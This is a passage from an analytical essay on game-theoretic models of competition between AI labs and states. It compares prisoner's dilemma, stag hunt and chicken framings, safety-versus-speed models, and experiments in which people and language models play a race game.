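The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, more than the 60 each country gets when both stay at baseline. Both accelerate, and each ends up with 50.

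If c is 18, however, a country that accelerates alone expects only 58, so both countries staying at baseline becomes an equilibrium. Both accelerating remains an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. So despite its title, the RAND report treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma only if the players think the advantage of being first outweighs the danger.

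An essay of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, attacks the common assumption directly. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium for AI seems "extremely unstable". Another writer, Hunter Ash, thinks deterrence could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50 percent. The essay's own model has two sides that can either build superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, or not build it. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get zero. A side that builds alone loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs it D, and otherwise wins W. Building alone is worse than joint restraint if

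q × D > (1 − q) × W

or, rearranged, if q is greater than W / (W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Ash's 50 percent is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. Below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt, because building is still the best response to a rival that builds.

Both models therefore produce a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is low and a stag hunt when it is high, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. They differ in the payoff from mutual restraint. In the RAND model, somebody still develops AGI, so a country that restrains itself along with its rival has an even chance of coming second, and its payoff is the average of A and B. In the essay, nobody builds anything, so the payoff is zero.

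Because of this difference, the fear of losing the race can undermine joint restraint in the RAND model but not in the essay's. In the RAND example with c = 18, if coming second becomes worse and B falls from 20 to 5, joint restraint yields 52.5 and accelerating alone yields 53.5, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In the essay's model, a side can lose the race only if its rival builds, so it has no reason to break a pause that the rival is keeping, however bad losing would be.

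The appropriate payoff depends on what the players might agree to. Two labs that both delay a release by three months will still compete afterwards, as in the RAND model. The essay's payoff of zero suits a lasting agreement not to build superintelligence at all. The essay therefore doesn't show that labs could easily agree to a short delay, and the RAND model doesn't show that a ban must collapse.

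Both models assume that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but their model uses the same cost c whether one country accelerates or both do, so chicken can arise only if accelerating makes the world safer. If c were 10 with one country accelerating and 30 with both, a country left behind would expect a payoff of 34, and joining in would lower it to 30. It would do better to hold back, which makes the game chicken. They list a rising cost as a change that further work could make. In the essay, the first superintelligence determines the outcome. Its author accepts in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, restraint might become the best response even to a rival that builds. If the two AIs have independent chances of causing doom, and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens once q exceeds about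 11 percent.

The essay argues that the people who matter are already worried enough for the game to be a stag hunt. It notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. But 10 percent is exactly the threshold for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and not everyone would accept that ratio. A reader of the essay points out that for a powerful individual, winning might mean living more or less forever. If that makes winning as good as doom is bad, the threshold returns to 50 percent.

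One unworried lab is also enough to prevent joint restraint. Suppose lab B estimates the risks at 5, 45 and 60 percent, as in the stag hunt, while lab A estimates them at 5, 15 and 20. A ships whatever B does. B knows this and ships too, although it would have been willing to wait if A had shared its estimates. This problem doesn't arise in either model because both labs are assumed to have the same estimates.

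A further complication is money earned along the way. In a repeated version of the RAND model, each round ends without AGI with probability p, and in such rounds the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C if both stay at baseline, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country picks one speed and sticks to it, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

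With the gain of 16 from before, c = 10 and p = 0.9, the left side is 0.67, so restraint survives if the baseline speed earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. This condition is hard to meet, since a country with faster progress probably has better products to sell. If accelerating alone brought in 2 more per round, c would have to exceed 34 for restraint to be stable, compared with 16 when only the final prize counts. So ordinary revenue can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If countries can also punish each other, a threat to accelerate permanently may keep both at baseline, provided AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and joint restraint earns more in the meantime than joint acceleration.

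There is almost no disagreement about what to do in practice. In every game Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so they recommend ways to verify what the other side is doing. The essay also regards verification and assurance as the hard part.

### People in a race game

These models assume that players calculate perfectly. The Anh Han and colleagues published a repeated race game in 2020, and researchers have since tried it on people and language models. In each round, companies divide a pot of 4 units in proportion to their speed. Safe development has a speed of 1 and Unsafe development a speed of 1.5, and a company that plays Safe pays 1 unit for safety. Two safe companies earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each. An unsafe company facing a safe one earns 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4, and the safe one earns 0.6. Two unsafe companies earn 2 each. Each company's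 speeds add up over the rounds, and the company with the highest total at the end wins a prize of 100, split equally in a tie.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used the two-player version. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine rounds. The winner, or both players in a tie, could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

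Suppose first that each company must play Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. Two safe companies earn 59 each over nine rounds. A company that is always unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it escapes the setback, but its expected payoff falls below 59 once the maximum risk passes 51.5 percent. Above that level, both companies playing Safe is an equilibrium. Both playing Unsafe remains an equilibrium until the maximum risk reaches 92.1 percent, because a safe company that loses to an unsafe one earns only 5.4. Above about 13 percent, two safe companies can each expect to earn more than two unsafe ones, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma from there to 51.5 percent and a stag hunt from 51.5 to 92.1 percent. None of the experiment's three maximum risks falls in the prisoner's dilemma range.

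These thresholds disappear when companies can vary their play. A company that plays Unsafe once and then always plays Safe finishes half a step ahead of a rival that always plays Safe. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 percent, it wins the prize of 100 with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three levels of maximum risk once the researchers include strategies that copy the rival's last move. At 10 and 60 percent, the equilibrium strategies start with Unsafe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy starts with Safe and then copies the rival. It does well against an unsafe rival by staying half a step behind, because only a winner can have a setback in this model, though most real disasters could also harm the company in second place.

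The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 of them completed the task. Participants played anonymously in pairs and could see each other's past choices, earnings and accumulated risk. They received £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5. The prize for winning the race was worth £2.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The researchers also measured willingness to take risks beforehand with a choice of gambles, and it didn't predict who would play Unsafe. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that people responded to the risk, because 69 percent of that group came from South Africa,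 compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

An evolutionary version of the theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts Unsafe play in 99, 98 and 2 percent of choices at the three levels when selection is strong. The researchers had to add a lot of randomness to fit the model to people's choices. Those choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, even though the best strategy should have changed.

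Participants who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. A stag hunt player who was losing trust would behave this way. But people also usually play a repeated prisoner's dilemma this way, with many copying the other side's last move, so the pattern doesn't show which of the two games the participants were playing.

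The evidence that players take more risk when they are behind, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result just reaches statistical significance in one analysis (p = 0.048) and misses it in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a safe rival, being further ahead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe. The researchers also looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed. It is plausible that labs take more risks when they fall behind, but this experiment is a reason to test the idea again, with the prediction written down first.

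### Language models in the same games

Results for language models vary much more. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, copies of the same model played the race against each other. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. As the maximum risk rose, Gemini 3 Flash's share of Unsafe choices fell from 100 percent to 72 and then 54. GPT-5-nano's share stayed between 12 and 15 percent at all three risk levels.

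The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. The instructions could include a sentence describing the company's executive, with six versions ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious version to the least cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A lab that asked such a model for strategic advice might get an answer that reflects the attitude toward risk expressed in its own question.

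It is also doubtful that the models were working out best responses. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly reconstructed the current state of a race in only 37 percent of cases and calculated an expected payoff in 17 percent. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, how strongly the model responded to the surrounding story depended on which letter meant Safe. The larger models may understand the game better, but the paper reports no such test for them.

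The study also included races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of cases, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of adding a competitor, because the payoffs change as well. Five safe companies sharing a pot of 4 get 0.8 each and pay 1 for safety, so each loses 0.2 a round, whereas two safe companies each earn 1.

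*GT-HarmBench* tests models on written scenarios instead of a race. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Across 15 models, choices gave the two sides their highest joint payoff an average of 47 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent in stag hunts and 77 percent in games of chicken. The figure for chicken isn't comparable with the others, because in that game an outcome where only one side gives way often counts as equal to one where both do.

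Individual models' scores are odd if the models were pursuing their own side's interest. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperating is never the best response, but in only 31 percent of the stag hunts, where it is the best response to a cooperative partner. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 70 percent of the stag hunts, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent and 20 percent.

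The way the researchers built the benchmark is more informative than the scores about which game the labs are playing. They started from a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks and used a language model, GPT-5.1, to identify which of six standard games could describe each one. The model classified 604 of the risks as involving several actors making strategic choices, and matched each of these with three games on average. A verbal description such as "companies cut corners on safety because they compete" evidently fits a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and sometimes chicken equally well. Two people who later sorted 30 of the finished scenarios gave the same answer for 26. But the scenarios specify which outcomes each actor prefers, and nobody has specified this for the real labs.

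### What play for small stakes can show

In an experiment of this kind, the experimenter chooses the payoffs, so the results can't show which game the labs are playing. They can show whether players with known payoffs behave as the theory predicts. The people in the race game mostly did not, which is a reason for caution about any forecast of a lab's behavior based only on a table of payoffs.

It is much harder to say whether labs would behave the same way. A participant who lost the race missed a prize of £2, and a setback could only take away money won minutes earlier and harmed nobody else. The participants were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, and the session took about 20 minutes. A lab's leaders can take months over a decision, with lawyers and worried employees involved, and they may know the rival's leaders personally. Larger stakes might make them calculate more carefully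 or make them more afraid of losing, and these results don't show which. An experiment with a shared disaster would at least come closer to the situation labs describe.

To identify which game a lab is playing, we need to know whether it would rather wait or ship if it were certain that its rival would wait, and which it would choose if it were certain that its rival would ship. A lab that would ship in both cases is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that would copy its rival is in a stag hunt, and one that would do the opposite is in a game of chicken. Investigators could ask lab leaders both questions in confidence, though leaders have reasons to exaggerate their willingness to wait. Past behaviour is ambiguous, since a lab that held back when its rival did may have had nothing ready to release. Both questions are also limited to waiting or shipping, while a real lab can ship with more or less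 of the safety work done.

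## Why competition lowers safety

More safety work usually delays release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a delay risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Gan calls this the contest part of the incentive to race, separate from impatience and the hazard externality. In several models of this part, each lab chooses a level of safety instead of choosing between Ship and Delay. Competition usually lowers that level. How far it falls depends mostly on whether a small lead is enough to win.

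### The leader and the laggard

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several labs racing to build the first AI. Each lab has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk.

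A lab values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e, its enmity, is how much it dislikes that outcome. The lab doesn't mind who wins safely if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

A lab can have high enmity without hating anyone. Suppose a lab values winning at 100, losing safely at 0 and a disaster at −100. A safe loss is then halfway between disaster and victory, so the lab's enmity, e, is 0.5. If the lab instead values a disaster at −900, a safe loss is nine tenths of the way from disaster to victory, and e is 0.1. A lab that fears disaster more therefore has lower enmity, even if it wants to win just as much.

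Now take two labs that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap G. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − G. By going just below it, the laggard gets a payoff of almost s − G. By letting the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − G ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ G/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses G/e, or 1 if G/e is larger than 1.

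With G = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.3 if the leader won. When the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard can win only with a safety level below 0.2, so winning would be worth less to it than the 0.2 it gets if the leader wins.

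This leaves both labs worse off. If both took full precautions, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the laggard could then win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, which would give it nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The result matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula, although they say little about what the laggard does. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model and also derive the laggard's safety level, which is (1 − e) × G/e, or 0.2 in the example. The two labs' scores are then equal, and the equilibrium requires the leader to win the tie. If the leader were any more careful, it would lose. Because the laggard loses, it cannot cause a disaster, but its low safety level prevents the leader from raising its own.

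A larger lead or lower enmity makes the leader safer. Doubling G to 0.4, or halving e to 0.25, raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If the labs are exactly level, however, G/e is zero for any enmity above zero. Both labs would then take no precautions and disaster would be certain, even if they feared it a thousand times more than they wanted to win. This implausible result follows from the rule that the highest score always wins.

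### How many labs, and what they know

Labs rarely know the size of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which labs know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their model draws each lab's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race and a lab gains little by skipping precautions. At the highest enmity, e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

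| What labs know | Two labs, μ = 2 | Five labs, μ = 2 | Two labs, μ = 10 | Five labs, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Risk usually rises with the number of labs. When every lab's capability is known, it rises because the best two labs are likely to be closer together. At μ = 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 with two labs and 0.33 with five. The exception in the table is when labs know only their own capability and μ is large. Only weak labs take risks in that case, and a weak lab seldom beats four others.

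The labs are safest when they know nothing. Suppose two such labs are both fully safe, with μ = 2. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 55 percent of the time instead of 50, but a tenth of its wins end in disaster. Its expected payoff is about 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 it had before. But if it knew its rival was ahead by 0.05, the same cut would turn a certain defeat into a certain win.

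Learning about rivals as well as oneself can also raise the risk. If labs know only their own capability, a careless lab wins only when all the labs are weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. If they know everyone's, two strong labs with similar capability will cut safety too. But a lab may also learn that it has a comfortable lead and can therefore be careful. With two labs, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent if they know only their own capability and 42 percent if they also know each other's.

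Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of these effects in the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind, and it put its own satellite into orbit four months later. The Soviet Union also boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The United States feared that it was far behind and built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show which effect is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information.

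### When the least careful lab sets the level

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a model in which labs choose restrictions on a technology that they will all use, such as limits on what an AI may do independently. Looser restrictions make a lab's product stronger, but if any lab loosens them past an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits all the labs. The risk therefore depends only on the lab with the loosest restrictions.

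If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a prize, and lab i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where α measures how much strength matters. At α = 3, a lab whose restrictions are twice as loose as its only rival's wins 89 percent of the time. The riskiest lab is therefore the favourite but doesn't win for certain, except in the limit where α becomes infinitely large. A catastrophe costs each lab 1, winning is worth π and losing is worth 0. Labs can have different values of π, and one that cares more about safety relative to winning has a lower π.

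Suppose lab A is stricter than lab B. B's choice already determines the risk of catastrophe, so A can raise its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions to B's level, without adding any risk. A will therefore always do so, and all labs will have the same restrictions in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which no lab chooses at random).

For a shared level to last, no lab can want to go beyond it. The lab with the highest π is the first that would, so its preferences alone determine which levels are possible. Polborn works through an example in which risk rises in proportion to x. With two labs, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

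P = 1 / (1 + 4(1 + π/2) / (απ))

where π belongs to the more reckless lab. If the prize is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost (π = 0.1), P is 6.7 percent at α = 3 and 42 percent at α = 30. A lab without rivals would accept no risk at all, because it would win anyway. There is always another equilibrium in which every lab removes all its restrictions, and if α is high enough it is the only one, however small the prize.

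Suppose lab A has π = 0.01. At α = 3, two labs like A could settle at a risk of 0.7 percent. If A's rival has π = 0.1, both labs end up at 6.7 percent, the same as if A were no more careful than its rival. Even if A became ten times more worried about catastrophe, the risk would stay at 6.7 percent. To lower it, A would have to change what its rival wants or what its rival can gain by being reckless.

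But the argument for copying the rival holds only if A adds no risk by loosening its restrictions as long as B's are at least as loose. That makes sense if both labs are approaching the same unknown danger with similar systems. It fails if the labs' accidents are independent, because A's restrictions then reduce the total risk. The argument also requires A to value the prize, because if π is zero, A gains nothing by loosening its restrictions and might as well keep them.

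In this model, loosening restrictions also costs nothing. Polborn notes that if x stood for a costly investment instead, a lab with a much lower value of winning might choose a lower x than the others. But real safety work costs money, so labs have a financial reason to do less of it.

Polborn's model also differs from *Racing to the Precipice* on how the number of labs affects risk. As long as no lab values winning more than it fears catastrophe, the risk is highest with two labs. At α = 30 and π = 0.1, going from two labs to five lowers the risk from 42 to 32 percent. It falls because a lab that slightly loosens its restrictions is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while the direct harm it would suffer from a catastrophe is the same.

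*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk. A competition authority asking whether a merger of two labs would make AI safer could therefore find a model to support either answer. To choose between them, it would have to establish whether the merged lab would keep both labs' resources and how much a small advantage is worth in that market.

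### Taking away the cliff

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why disaster is certain when two equal labs compete. If the highest score always wins, a lab that is just behind can cut safety by a tiny amount and jump from certain defeat to certain victory. This jump, which the post calls a cliff, is worth a small enough increase in the probability of disaster to the lab, however bad the disaster is.

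The post then lets the chance of winning change smoothly. For a small shift of resources from safety to speed, a lab gains only if

(percentage fall in its chance of safe AI) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < share of value lost if the rival wins

The share on the right compares the expected value of a rival winning with the expected value of the lab winning, so it depends on how safe each one is.

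Suppose two labs each have an even chance of winning and an 80 percent chance that their AI will be safe if they do. Each values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, so the right side is 0.5. One lab considers cutting safety work, which would lower its chance of safe AI from 80 to 76 percent, a fall of 5 percent. If the cut raised its chance of winning from 50 to 53 percent, a rise of 6 percent, the left side would be 5/6, or about 0.83, and the lab should keep its safety work. If the cut raised its chance of winning to 60 percent, a rise of 20 percent, the left side would be 5/20, or 0.25, and the lab should make the cut. Without a cliff, a lab therefore needs a substantial gain in speed to justify a loss of safety. If the rival is so much safer that the lab would rather see it win, the lab should put more into safety even if that slows it down.

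Smoothness doesn't always make labs safe. Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance of winning and a 90 percent chance of building a safe AI if it wins, while its reckless rival's AI has only a 30 percent chance of being safe. The lab doesn't care who wins, so its enmity in the earlier model is zero. If it shifted resources until it was as reckless as the rival, its chance of winning would rise steadily to 50 percent and its chance of building a safe AI would fall steadily to 30 percent.

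The post's original answer for this case was wrong. A reader corrected the algebra, and the author agreed that the lab should shift resources to speed as long as its chance of winning is below 25 percent. At that point its own safety has dropped to 67.5 percent, but the overall chance of disaster has fallen from 64 to about 61 percent. A lab that cares only about avoiding disaster may therefore reduce its own safety when a more reckless lab is likely to win. The calculation assumes that the rival's behaviour stays fixed and relies on the lab's own estimate of how reckless the rival is.

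Emery-Xu and colleagues smooth the race in a different way. They keep capability minus safety as the score but let the lower score win sometimes. If lab A's score exceeds lab B's by D, A wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mD))

where e is the constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. As m approaches infinity, the highest score always wins and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

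With two equally capable labs, the equilibrium is easy to calculate. Each wins half the time, so lowering its safety by a small amount d costs a lab d/2. Its chance of winning rises by md/4, and replacing a rival's win with its own is worth enmity × s. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = 2 / (m × enmity)

and labs choose full safety if this is above 1. At an enmity of 0.5 and m = 4, a lead of 0.1 in score wins 60 percent of the time, and both labs are fully safe. At m = 10, the same lead wins 73 percent of the time, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. At m = 20, the lead wins 88 percent of the time and the risk is 80 percent. With the cliff, disaster was certain.

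Lower enmity makes an even bigger difference. Two level labs that fear disaster nine times as much as they want to win have an enmity of 0.1. They choose full safety at any m up to 20, whereas with the cliff they take no precautions. For labs that are not level, smoothing may matter much less. In the example with G = 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 51 percent at m = 10, compared with 60 percent when the highest score always wins.

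So without the cliff, competition still lowers safety, but only where a small advantage wins often enough and losing is bad enough compared with a disaster. Even close competitors can keep some safety. Polborn's model, which has no cliff at ordinary values of α, gives a similar result. In the two-lab example, competition always adds some risk, ranging from under 1 percent to over 40 percent depending on α and π.

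The warning about information also becomes weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is high, labs knowing each other's capabilities is riskier than each knowing only its own, but otherwise it is safer. In their main example, the effect reverses at m = 6. A reader of the LessWrong post had explained the original result in much the same way. According to the reader, not knowing rivals' capabilities softens the sharp cutoff between winning and losing, and if uncertainty about the winner has already softened it, a little more information probably does no harm. The reader adds that a lab can capture a lot of value without being first to market.

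That last point fits today's AI products better than it fits a race for a single, overwhelming technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence in which the capability needed is known with certainty. This makes the outcome deterministic and brings back the cliff. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rose in a similar way during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed considerably, and the American and British governments expected extra effort to bring results. Nobody has measured m for AI, but labs act on what they believe about it. Exaggerated confidence that a breakthrough is near could therefore lower safety even if the race is quite uncertain.

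*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety counts too, part of the benefit of each lab's precautions goes to its rival, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both labs take fewer of them. Suppose the labs know nothing about their capabilities, enmity is 1 and both labs' precautions count equally. Each lab then chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's counted, provided that neither level is at the maximum. The assumption that both labs' safety counts seems more realistic, since several labs already run powerful models.

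### Failures that customers notice

In all these races, safety work makes a lab less likely to win. Preventing many ordinary failures has the opposite effect, because customers prefer a product that works. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would cost the agency money and damage its reputation. If the agency trains the model further to prevent such accidents, its costs fall and it takes business from other agencies.

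Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit. The company that supplies the AI model may spend too little, because the agencies don't pay it the full value of its safety work. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks, for which the incentive to spend on safety is much weaker. Customers can leave an agency that gives them bad advice, but they can't compare products by their chance of causing a disaster that has never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should produce considerable spending against many types of accident, while frontier companies neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes.

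Competition can also lead a firm to delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy AI too early when moving first gives them an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment instead of running their own. A lab with unfinished filters might let its rival release first and see which attacks get through. If both labs wait for each other, a model whose benefits outweigh its risks could come out later than it should.

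## How rivals respond when one lab slows down

The direct effect of one lab slowing down is the change in total risk if its rivals carry on as before. The indirect effect comes from how those rivals respond. If they slow down too, total risk falls by more than it would have from the direct effect alone, but if they speed up, it falls by less and may even rise.

Economists call the labs' speeds strategic complements if a lab's best response to a slower rival is to slow down as well, and strategic substitutes if its best response is to speed up. The players' choices are complements in a stag hunt, where each copies the other, and substitutes in chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player's best response is the same whatever the rival does, so slowing down has no indirect effect through the rival's response.

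In an example of substitutes, lab B could speed up by spending 15 units on extra chips. While lab A keeps its present pace, speeding up would bring B only 10 units of new business, so B keeps its current schedule. If A slows down, some of A's customers start looking elsewhere, and speeding up would bring B 25 units, so B speeds up. If A's slowdown removes two percentage points of risk and B's response adds three, total risk rises by one point.

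### When a promise to go slower pays

As an example of complements, suppose labs A and B each divide their resources between speed and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total resources the two labs put into speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster equals the share of its own resources that it put into speed. A lab gets 100 if it wins safely, 0 if its rival wins safely, and −100 if either lab causes a disaster. In equilibrium, each lab puts 20 percent of its resources into speed. The risk of disaster is then 20 percent, and each lab's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20.

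If A commits to 15 percent, B's best response is to cut its own speed from 20 percent to 18. B is now the more likely winner, so its own safety matters more to it. The risk falls to 16.6 percent, and A's expected payoff rises to 22. A gains from its restraint only because B responds. If B stayed at 20, the risk would fall only to 17.9 percent, and A would win less often, so its expected payoff would drop to 18.6.

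B has to believe that A will keep its promise. Once B has slowed to 18 percent, A would do best by going back up to about 19 percent, which would give it a payoff of 23 instead of 22. If B expects A to do this, it has less reason to slow down. B also gains more from A's promise than A does, since B's payoff rises from 20 to 28, so each lab would prefer the other to make the promise.

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has the same trade-off between speed and safety. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, if a firm convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In the model, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private labs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has claimed that a careful lab can start a "race to the top",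 which also depends on rivals following.

The model may also help explain why companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to give up safety to keep pace, so a firm may want the rule for its own benefit. A lab's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would slow down alone.

### Racing for something nobody wants

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

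Suppose two evenly matched labs are racing to build AGI, and whoever wins has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth −100 to each lab, winning safely is worth 40, and losing safely is worth 0. Even a lab that was certain to win would expect 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30, so both labs would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a lab that stays in the race expects 0.25 × 40 − 50 = −40, while one that drops out expects −50 if its rival goes on as before, so each lab stays in.

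Making the disaster worse doesn't necessarily change this. If each lab lost 1,000 in it, staying would be worth −490 and leaving −500. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It argues that, contrary to a common intuition, a big enough shared catastrophe won't necessarily make players hold back. But it finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment, even when the worst outcome is existential.

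In the example, though, the lab stays only because it expects that leaving would barely change the risk. With a loss of 100, leaving is better if it would lower the risk from 50 percent to below 40, perhaps because a rival without a competitor can be more careful. With a loss of 1,000, lowering the risk to anything below 49 percent is enough. So a very large catastrophe gives a lab a strong reason to stop if leaving would lower the risk even slightly. "We may as well participate" is a weak argument for a lab whose rivals are going fast mainly because of it.

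In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size they expect to lose, but they race anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. According to the Harris School's account, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then do more safety work as well as move faster. A cap on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe.

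### When a laggard gambles

A lab that slows down may also change how far behind its rivals are. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a player that is behind will deploy a technology it doesn't yet understand. Their players are two states competing for a military or political advantage, but the reasoning could apply to labs.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each period. In every period it can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but the risk of disaster is higher when a state deploys the most capable version it can build than when it deploys a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, deployment always works and is completely safe. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for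 both states if there is a disaster, and −e for losing, where e is again called enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a laggard will certainly lose unless it deploys now. Its best version has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise does nothing. If the laggard waits, it gets −e. If it deploys, it expects −0.2 − 0.5e. It therefore gambles if

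0.5e > 0.2

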